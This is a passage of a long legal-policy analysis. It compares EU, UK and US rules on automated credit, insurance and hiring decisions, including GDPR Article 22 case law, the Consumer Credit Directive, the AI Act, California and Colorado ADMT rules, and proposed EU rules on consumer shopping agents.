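The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, quotes the fact that mattered most, which was that a low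 score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in legal protection. The applicant could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank would have made one, but it usually would not know enough about the score to explain it.

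The judgment also settled an older argument about the phrase "right not to be subject", which some lawyers thought let firms automate decisions until somebody objected. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A lender therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it starts automating decisions.

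It is still hard to tell when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose score is below a certain level. Another refuses 60, because its staff also look at bank statements and talk to the applicants. The same score would probably count as a decision at the first bank but not at the second. The scoring agency's legal duties therefore depend on how lenders use its score, which it may not know.

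A credit agency may also struggle to find an exception under Article 22. It has no contract with the applicant, but it could argue that the lender's contract is enough because the article refers to a contract with "a data controller". The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was a valid legal authorisation. In Austria, a case against the credit agency KSV1870 has tested its automated scoring under the same article.

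### How much a firm must explain

When a firm makes a decision that Article 22 covers, the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had gone against her. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, the agency that made the assessment, to explain it.

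The court held that the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the consumer could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The agency might instead tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

But the judgment does not settle which change a firm should describe when any of several would have led to a different decision. A firm might tell the woman with a stranger's debt in her file about her card balances but not about the debt.

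Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. A country cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

The duty to explain what the firm "actually applied" is a serious obstacle to using language models, because the reasons a model generates may not match how it produced a recommendation. The Dutch data protection authority's April 2026 draft on explanations suggests that firms using opaque language models may be unable to comply. A lender could reduce the problem by using a language model to collect documents and a simple scoring formula to make the decision. It could then explain the formula, but would still have to check that the model had read the documents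 correctly.

Regulators have begun to fine firms for poor explanations. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give adequate reasons to several customers who asked why its software had refused their credit card applications despite their good credit. The authority did not fine the company for using software to decide. The maximum fine for such breaches is €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a large bank could be fined far more.

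### The new rules on consumer credit

Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer actually makes the decision and treats the score as advice. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 fills much of this gap. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that each EU country had to pass.

Article 18(8) of the directive gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment is only partly automated. This right includes asking the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Applicants can also give their own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

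The two articles overlap, but neither covers everything that the other does.

| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | Directive Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone refuses a €10,000 consumer loan | Applies | Applies |
| A loan officer refuses it after weighing a score with other evidence | Does not apply | Applies |
| Software alone refuses a mortgage | Applies | Does not apply |
| Software alone rejects a tenant | Applies, if the effect is significant | Does not apply |

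The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers that earlier rules left out. It excludes mortgages, which have their own directive.

Within consumer credit, the directive is broader than Article 22 because nobody has to prove that a human reviewer was only there for show. A bank cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer's signature, as some firms might try to do under Article 22. The directive is weaker in one way, because Article 18(8) lets a lender automate as much as it likes and gives applicants rights afterwards, while Article 22 requires the lender to justify full automation in advance. Lenders in the EU have to comply with both.

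Other parts of Articles 18 and 19 affect what a reviewer can do. Lenders may not use health data, other sensitive data or information from social networks to assess creditworthiness. If a lender refuses an application, it must tell the applicant if the assessment used automated processing and how to contest the assessment. If it refuses because of a credit database search, it must also give the applicant the result and identify the database. The woman would then know which agency holds the stranger's debt.

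A reviewer cannot approve a loan out of sympathy, because the lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the repayments. The reviewer can still correct the assessment by removing a false debt or adding income that the software missed. The directive does not require the reviewer to be independent of the lender.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR and the credit directive give rights to individual applicants, while the EU's AI Act, a law on the safety of AI systems, works mainly through institutional oversight. The Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The high-risk list makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, and it does not include car insurance.

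Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The article requires at least two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. It does not require somebody to approve every loan.

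Article 26 applies to the firms that use these systems, such as banks and insurers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and make sure any data they feed into it are relevant. They must tell people when the system helps make a decision about them. Banks can meet some of these duties through the internal controls that financial law already requires.

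Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the firm to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so an insurer cannot avoid this duty by having an employee sign off on a premium. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may matter more for health insurance than for consumer loans, which Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already covers.

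Some credit scores come from software that the AI Act does not define as an AI system. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as the fixed if-then procedures that many German banks use. European Commission guidelines from 2025 also exclude some uses of logistic regression, the method behind many traditional scores. How far this exempts ordinary credit scoring is debatable. If most of it is exempt, the Act will do little for borrowers at lenders that have kept their older models. The GDPR and the credit directive do not depend on this distinction, because they refer to automated processing rather than AI.

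The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes credit and insurance. The text attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to national authorities that were not ready. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on firms, but it depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so consumers may find it hard to use before December 2027.

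### The dispute over changing Article 22

The postponement was one part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The other part, which is still under negotiation, would change Article 22. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) started this process in November 2025.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission wanted to replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which firms may make them. The Commission also wanted to let firms use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

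The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, did not accept the Commission's change at first. In early 2026, a first draft of their position would have dropped it and kept the existing prohibition, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform*. By June they had moved closer to the Commission. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft of 22 June, appears to restore the "right not to be subject" but keeps the point about contracts. Under its introductory text, a firm may automate a decision even if a person could also make it, but should choose the least intrusive automated method if several work equally well.

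According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. The proposed wording of Article 22 may have changed between June and October, and it can change again. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text with the Commission's help. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) cites a report by the privacy group noyb that most members of the centre-right group in Parliament lean towards looser digital rules, while the centre-left has tried to keep the current law. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

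Supporters argue that the change would give firms legal certainty. A person could make almost any credit decision, so a strict reading of "necessary" would prevent lenders from using an exception that seems designed for contracts like theirs. Industry groups have welcomed the Commission's clarification for this reason. The Commission expects the whole package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers many other changes, so it is weak evidence for this one.

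EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objects that the Commission's version turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into something closer to permission. In an interview with Vorniceanu (2026) in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, EDRi policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal argues that if "necessary" depends on how a firm designs its service, the firm can make automation lawful by building a business that cannot run without it. The EU's data protection authorities also support keeping the prohibition in principle.

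Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to past cases, including the Uber drivers'. Its researchers concluded that Uber would have had a stronger argument, because it could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts even if people could have done the work. They are probably right about necessity, but Uber had also failed to hear the drivers. The June draft keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, so a firm that ignored its drivers or borrowers would still break the law.

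Another part of the package may matter more to individual applicants. Under the June draft, a firm could refuse a request for personal data if it gave evidence that the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Firms should still have to answer someone who wants to check a credit file for mistakes, since accuracy is a central aim of data protection law. But a lender may call a request abusive if the person is gathering evidence to sue over a refused loan. The Uber drivers used such requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work.

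### Britain's more permissive rule

Britain has already made a larger change than the one the EU is debating. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles took effect in February 2026.

A British lender no longer has to show that full automation is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Like any firm that handles personal data, it still needs a legal ground, but it can now rely on its own legitimate interests if these outweigh the harm to the applicant. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data such as health records, so they still apply to a life insurer that uses medical records but not to a lender that uses only financial data.

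In return, a firm that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must provide four safeguards under Article 22C:

- It must give the person information about the decision.
- It must let them make representations about it.
- It must let them obtain human intervention.
- It must let them contest the decision.

The Act also changes the test for whether a decision is automated. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, which the British data protection regulator wrote for the old law, defined a "solely" automated process as one that is totally automated and excludes human influence. Taken literally, this could let a firm escape the rules with a trivial human contribution, although the regulator did not accept rubber-stamping. Under Article 22A, the test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision,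 and firms must consider how far they reached it through profiling, which includes credit scoring. Ministers can make regulations under Article 22D on what counts as meaningful, so they could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

The regulator's older guidance is no longer reliable on when a firm may automate, because it describes exceptions that most British lenders no longer need. Its warning against token human involvement still fits the new test. A lender that wants to stay outside the safeguards needs evidence that its staff really influence decisions, such as records of how long they spend on each file and whether they can obtain new facts.

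Britain's approach has some support from the research on human review, because it sends reviewers to disputed cases, where mistakes are usually more common. It also removes the incentive to employ people merely to sign decisions.

British law is weaker in one respect: it now relies more on applicants to complain. Under the EU's rule, a regulator can challenge a lender's use of automation even if no customer has objected, because the lender must fit one of the exceptions before it automates any decision. A British regulator can still check whether a lender provides the four safeguards and handles data fairly, but it can no longer object that the automation was unnecessary. If British borrowers contest decisions as rarely as American patients appeal denied claims, most wrongful refusals will never reach the human reviewer the lender must provide.

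## What does American law require?

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. Federal law regulates the credit decision itself, so a person refused credit has the same rights whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. In January 2027, California and Colorado will add rules about the technology. Only one of the two states will let a firm avoid its rules by having a person make the decision.

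### Reasons and corrections under federal law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 requires lenders to explain refusals. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which contains the Act's detailed rules, a lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that her score was too low. It has to name the facts that lowered the score, such as a debt in collection.

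The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders pick these facts by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. In the example of the $10,000 loan, a similar choice determined whether the stranger's debt or the woman's card balances seemed to matter most. She would probably see both on a real notice, because lenders often list up to four reasons.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives her a way to get the debt removed from her credit report. If a lender refuses her because of a report, it must tell her which agency supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute the entry. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and must delete anything it cannot verify. If the lender instead approves the loan on much worse terms because of the report, it generally has to tell her so or show her the credit score. This gives some warning to people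 who would otherwise assume that a high rate was normal. But neither Act entitles her to have a person reconsider the loan.

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB published guidance on credit refusals based on complex models. A lender had to give the reasons for a refusal even if its model was hard to interpret, and it could not tick the closest item on a standard form if that was not the real reason. The CFPB can withdraw guidance easily, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects. But the duty to give specific reasons does not depend on guidance, because it is in the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB rewrote parts of Regulation B in 2026, but its main changes concerned discrimination.

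### The dispute over unintended discrimination

ECOA bars lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises. For decades, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, so a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate.

The CFPB removed this rule in April 2026, effective 21 July. It now interprets ECOA as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the CFPB has taken that position. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

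The lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited probably charged women too much for their risk, though nothing suggests that it did so intentionally. Under the CFPB's interpretation, women could not challenge such prices under ECOA unless they could prove intentional discrimination.

The change also weakens the legal reason to look for a less discriminatory model. Two firms that help lenders find unintended bias, BLDS and SolasAI, expect to lose business, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues said they tested their models mainly because government examiners inspected this work. Lenders still have some legal reasons to test. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some states have their own discrimination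 laws.

BLDS, SolasAI and two advocacy groups sued the CFPB in May 2026, arguing that ECOA itself allows disparate-impact claims and that the regulator had no power to remove them. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so lenders can follow it while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, and thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

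### California's rules

Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), firms that already use automated decision-making technology to make significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny housing, education, work, health care or financial services such as loans. The definition does not mention prices, so a decision to charge someone a high interest rate may fall outside it.

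The rules apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making, or comes so close that the firm uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they meet all three parts of a test:

- They know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

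An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also included technology that substantially helps people decide. This could have covered a credit score that a loan officer treats as advice. Critics included the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), which complained that the draft conflicted with existing rights and exemptions.

Before a firm collects personal information for such a system, it must tell the consumer what decision the system will make and how it works. The consumer can opt out, and the notice must explain how the firm would then decide. If she opts out after the system has started using her information, the firm has 15 business days to stop. She can also ask afterwards how the system processed her information, what output it produced about her and how the firm used it. The firm does not have to reveal trade secrets.

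The firm does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the output and consider whatever the consumer submits. Separate exceptions cover some hiring, admissions and pay decisions.

An appeal would probably help the woman whose credit file lists a stranger's debt more than an opt-out would. By the time she appealed, she would know about the refusal and could send evidence that the debt was not hers. She would have to opt out before she knew anything was wrong, and a loan officer who read the same file would see the same false debt. Many applicants may not opt out at all, since most people in the survey by Bambauer and Risch preferred an algorithm for a bank loan.

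But California's rules may not apply to her loan. The state's privacy law exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, already covers. This normally includes what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan. So although the regulations list lending as a significant decision, they may have little effect on ordinary bank loans. Colorado's law applies to several kinds of data that California's rules leave out (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

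### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This institutional oversight would have protected people who never complained. The replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on telling individuals about decisions and letting them respond.

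From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions in lending, housing, insurance, employment, education, health care and essential government services. It applies whenever an automated system "materially influences" a decision, which means that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants or recommending a result. Decisions about price are covered if the price is likely to limit someone's access to the service. A slightly higher interest rate would probably not qualify, but a rate that the borrower could not afford might.

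Firms must disclose that they use such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the result is bad for the consumer, the firm must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also explain how the consumer can find out more about the system and the data, and how to use two further rights.

One right the law gives consumers is to correct inaccurate personal data. It does not require firms to correct opinions, predictions or scores. A loan applicant could therefore dispute a recorded debt but not the lender's estimate that someone with her other characteristics has a 10% risk of default.

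The other is an opportunity for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available, understand the main factors behind the output and not simply default to it.

The attorney general's office published draft rules in August (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). Under the draft, a lender that sends a refused applicant the federal notice does not need to send a separate one, but it must still tell her about her state rights and how to get information about the system. If she asks for it, the lender must name each source of her data and, if a data broker or similar company supplied the data, the original source as well. This could lead the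 woman to the company that first reported the debt, as well as to the agency.

In some cases without a federal notice, the draft requires more detail than the statute does. A firm that relied on a risk score must disclose the score and the data behind it. A firm that cannot accurately explain the main reasons for the result would break the rules, so an opaque model would be risky to use. In one example from the draft, a tenant must pay a $2,500 deposit when others have paid as little as $1,500 for a flat of the same size. The landlord would have to explain that the system set a higher deposit because the tenant lacked a recent rental history.

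These details could change. The timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* allowed for a revised draft in September and comments until at least 26 October, with final rules due by 1 January. The regulators also asked the public which of two tests they should use to determine when a tool is covered, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

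Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) explains that until 2030, firms generally get 60 days to fix a problem first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The bill gives the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it needs the equivalent of 0.4 extra full-time employees. That is very little for a law that covers so many kinds of decision. A consumer whose lender ignores her request cannot sue under this law, so she would depend on the attorney general to act.

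### One refusal in two states

If the woman's lender must follow both states' rules and California exempts none of her data, then who made the decision matters a great deal in California and much less in Colorado.

| How the lender refuses the loan | Federal credit law | California's ADMT rules | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | Applies | Apply | Applies |
| An employee signs without reading the file | Applies | Apply | Applies |
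| A qualified employee weighs a score with other evidence | Applies | Do not apply | Applies if the score affected the outcome |

In the last case, the loan officer might accept the stranger's debt as hers because it is in the credit file. California would then give her no ADMT rights, although the same false information caused the refusal. She could still dispute that information under federal law. Colorado would also give her an explanation of the score's role and, if commercially reasonable, a review by another person.

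A reasonable argument for California's approach is that a second review will cost the lender money and may add little if a qualified person has already considered her case. But California's test does not require the person who decides to hear from her, and she is the one who can point out the false debt.

### The incentive to add a reviewer

California exempts firms from its notice, opt-out and access rules if a person really considers each case, which gives them a reason not to rely on software alone. A signature without real review does not qualify, but a firm may take the chance that the regulator will not notice.

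A lender with 1,000 applications would spend $40,000 to review every case properly at $40 each. Under the appeal exception, it could instead review only the appeals. Reviewing 80 appeals would cost $3,200, although the lender must still give notices and answer requests for access. Paying an employee $1 per case to sign the software's decisions would cost $1,000, and would break the rules if the lender then treated itself as exempt. Without the appeal exception, a lender that wanted to avoid opt-outs could save $39,000 by faking the review. With the exception, it would save only about $2,200 plus the cost of notices and access. The exception therefore saves honest firms money and also makes cheating less attractive.

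California also requires a covered firm to disclose the role of anyone whose involvement falls short of the test. A lender whose employee only signs the output would have to say so. If the lender falsely claimed to be exempt, it would send no notice, and its customers would not know they had anything to complain about. The regulator would have to inspect the lender's review records to catch it.

Colorado's statute removes most of this incentive, because a score can still influence a decision that a reviewer signs. Lenders there have other ways to limit their duties. One might argue that its staff would have refused the applicant anyway, so the score did not affect the outcome. Another might argue that human review is not "commercially reasonable", a term the statute does not define. That argument is more convincing for a $200 loan than for a $10,000 one.

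Human review after a refusal can also become a formality. Colorado bars reviewers from defaulting to the system's output. This is stricter than requiring that they have the authority to change it, but it is hard to enforce. Neither state's main text sets a minimum review time or requires firms to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch.

### Health insurance denials

Neither ADMT law does much to help patients whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment. California excludes information that its insurance code already covers, such as the details a policyholder sends with a claim. Colorado largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. It treats other insurers as compliant if they fall under a separate state law on insurers' use of data and algorithms.

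Some states have passed laws specifically about medical judgment in health coverage decisions. Since 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may use AI in the process, but it must take account of the patient's own medical history. Texas has barred automated systems from making medical necessity denials, even in part, since September 2025. An Arizona law that took effect in 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgment. Colorado's law on AI in health coverage decisions takes effect in January 2027.

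These laws generally let software approve treatment and require a clinician only for refusals, where a mistake can hurt the patient. Suppose that 13% of an insurer's proposed denials are wrong, the rate that the inspector general estimated for Medicare Advantage. A reviewer who corrected 40% of the wrong denials and reversed 5% of the right ones would correct about five mistakes per 100 cases and add about four. The corrections would give patients treatment they were entitled to, while most of the added mistakes would cost only the insurer, so the review can be worth the effort even though it barely reduces the total number of mistakes.

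A rule that requires a doctor to make the decision will not help if doctors sign denials in bulk, as Cigna's customers allege. Arizona requires individual review, which addresses this problem more directly, but a regulator would still have to check how much time doctors spend on each review.

State laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans and health plans that employers fund themselves. For Medicare Advantage, a federal rule requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it.

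### The federal challenge to state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cited Colorado's 2024 Act as an example of excessive regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress to override it or a court to strike it down.

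The AI company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. It argued that designing a model is a form of speech, and that the 2024 Act would force it to redesign its product to reflect the state's views on fairness. The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state AI law. National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot now that Colorado has dropped the duties on algorithmic discrimination.

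An order that the court issued on 27 April, at the request of both xAI and the attorney general, still limits enforcement of the new law. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If Colorado adopted the rules on 31 December and the court ruled on 1 April, for instance, the attorney general could not penalise a lender for ignoring the law between January, when it takes effect, and 15 April.

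The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has argued in a proposed policy statement that some state restrictions may conflict with federal law if they affect the accuracy of AI outputs. The statement was still a proposal in mid-October.

Supporters of a single national standard can point to the differences between California and Colorado. A lender that operates in both has to apply two definitions of a covered decision, two standards for human review and two sets of exemptions. With 50 such laws, small lenders might leave some states or avoid useful models, which would also hurt borrowers. The problem would be worst if states set conflicting requirements for the model itself, since a lender cannot easily build a different one for each state.

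Supporters of state laws reply that waiting for a national standard leaves people without protection. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes a supporter of the bill arguing that people denied housing, a job or health care deserve to know the criteria and correct mistakes. The CFPB's retreat on disparate impact strengthens this case. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the change guts the bureau's fair lending enforcement. States can fill part of the gap, as Massachusetts did in July 2025, when the student lender Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million to settle claims that its underwriting models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that it gave some refused applicants inaccurate reasons.

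The argument for uniformity is weaker against Colorado's new law than against the old one. Rules on notice, correction and review do not require a lender to change its model, and a lender that does not want several procedures can offer the most protective one everywhere. Colorado also lets one letter satisfy both federal and state law. A national standard could still be better for both lenders and borrowers if it gave borrowers real rights. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, overrides some state laws but also gives every American the right to dispute a false debt.

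## When may a consumer let software buy on their behalf?

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches online shops for its user, picks a product, orders it and pays. The consumer chooses this software, unlike the software a lender uses to decide about its customers. The user may ask for a single item or tell the agent to keep the household stocked with coffee and washing powder.

### What consent changes

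Someone who picks an agent, gives it a budget and can switch it off has accepted some risk of bad purchases, much like someone who sends a flatmate to the supermarket. She has little need for a hearing because she can change the instructions. The stakes are usually low too. A wrong box of washing powder costs a few euros, and EU shoppers can generally return goods they bought online within 14 days, though not perishable food. Things are different if the seller does the predicting, because the customer has delegated nothing. *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions* (Demirdag, 2022) mentions an Amazon patent for software that predicts what customers will buy and sends it before they order.

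A consumer who agrees to use an agent does not thereby agree to each purchase. The agent may compare forty products and order one, and the consumer cannot tell whether it chose the best product or the one whose seller paid the agent's provider. It may also misread an instruction and order twelve boxes instead of two, or accept terms that nobody has read, such as automatic renewal. People rarely read the terms when they shop for themselves either, and an agent could in principle check every clause.

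Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, reports that Christoph Busch, a legal scholar at the University of Osnabrück, argues that lawmakers must adapt consumer law to transactions carried out by machines. Much of that law concerns what a shopper sees on the screen, such as the price and the wording of the order button, but software may react to a web page quite differently than a person would.

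### How shopping agents choose

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI agent chose from a grid of products, some with labels such as "sponsored" or "overall pick". The agent made roughly 3,950 choices under most of the instructions tested. A regression separated the effects of position, labels, price and customer rating from the appeal of the product itself.

To make the September 2025 results easier to read, the table applies them to a hypothetical grid of eight products, four in each row, that would otherwise each have a 12.5% chance of selection. Its last row shows how much higher a product's rating had to be for the agent to accept a price of €40 instead of €30.

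| | Default instructions | Told to ignore position | Told to ignore position and prioritise price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row's share of purchases | 66% | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of choosing a product labelled "overall pick" | 56% | 39% | 16% |
| Chance of choosing a product labelled "sponsored" | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Extra rating needed to offset the higher price | 0.1 stars | 0.1 stars | 1.3 stars |

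The agent slightly avoided sponsored products, so a visible advertisement did not help the seller. The "overall pick" label more than quadrupled a product's chances of being chosen under the default instructions. A shop that controls such labels could therefore steer an agent without paying the agent's provider.

Position also mattered, as it did when Vohra and Ravikiran had language models rank applicants. Telling the agent to ignore position removed only part of the effect. The effect also changed over time. Under the default instructions, the top row's share would have been 59% in August. A user who tested an agent one month could not assume it would shop the same way the next.

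The instruction about price made the biggest difference. By default, the agent would pay an extra €10 on a €30 product for a rating a tenth of a star higher, which few people would do knowingly. Someone who cares about price has to tell the agent so, because setting a spending limit isn't enough. These agents date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently.

### Three settings and a price cap

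Article 26 of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal of 11 November, would regulate firms that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by an Irish law firm, explains that it covers both a retailer's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of these settings:

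- The user confirms every contract that the agent proposes.
- The user confirms only certain contracts, according to criteria that she sets, such as a maximum price.
- The user confirms none, and the agent buys alone.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show her basic information, including the price and the seller's identity, according to *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech technology magazine CIOtrends.

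Under a separate rule on steering, the agent must disclose if its provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, and must ask the user for confirmation. This applies even if the user has opted out of all confirmations.

Suppose a man tells an agent to keep his household stocked with washing powder, coffee and nappies, and to check with him only when an order costs more than €40. The table shows what would happen to three orders under his setting and the other two.

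| Proposed order | Confirm every contract | Confirm only above €40 | Confirm none |
|---|---|---|---|
| €32, provider has no link to the shop | Agent asks | Agent buys | Agent buys |
| €46, provider has no link to the shop | Agent asks | Agent asks | Agent buys |
| €32, shop pays the provider for the suggestion | Agent discloses and asks | Agent discloses and asks | Agent discloses and asks |

His cap limits each order but not his total spending. An agent that mistakenly placed the same €38 order three times in a week would spend €114 without asking him. The cap also doesn't make the agent look for lower prices. If it paid €38 every month for goods that another shop sold for €29, he would overpay by €108 a year. He would do better to add a monthly limit and an instruction to prioritise price, if the agent allowed both.

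The conflict rule gives providers a reason to charge users instead of sellers. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy without interruption, while one funded by sellers' payments for suggestions would have to stop and ask each time. William Fry describes this as making autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". People who can't afford a subscription might then get the agent that interrupts them.

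Lawyers have not settled some of the details. According to CIOtrends, Bristows considers it unclear whether a commission that a shop pays only after a completed sale counts as payment for "proposing" the contract. If it does not, that part of the rule might not cover a very common business model. It is also unclear whether a retailer always has a conflict of interest when its own assistant suggests its own goods. If so, a supermarket's assistant could never restock a customer's cupboard without asking, even though the customer knows whose assistant it is.

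### What the proposal leaves out

Article 26 does not cover financial services. Suppose the woman who wanted a $10,000 loan lived in the EU and asked an agent to find one. The Consumer Credit Directive would let her ask the lender to review its assessment, but Article 26 would not require the agent to disclose that a lender had paid the agent's provider, though other financial rules might. Even so, the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the article's purpose, because a badly chosen loan can cost a household far more than years of badly chosen washing powder.

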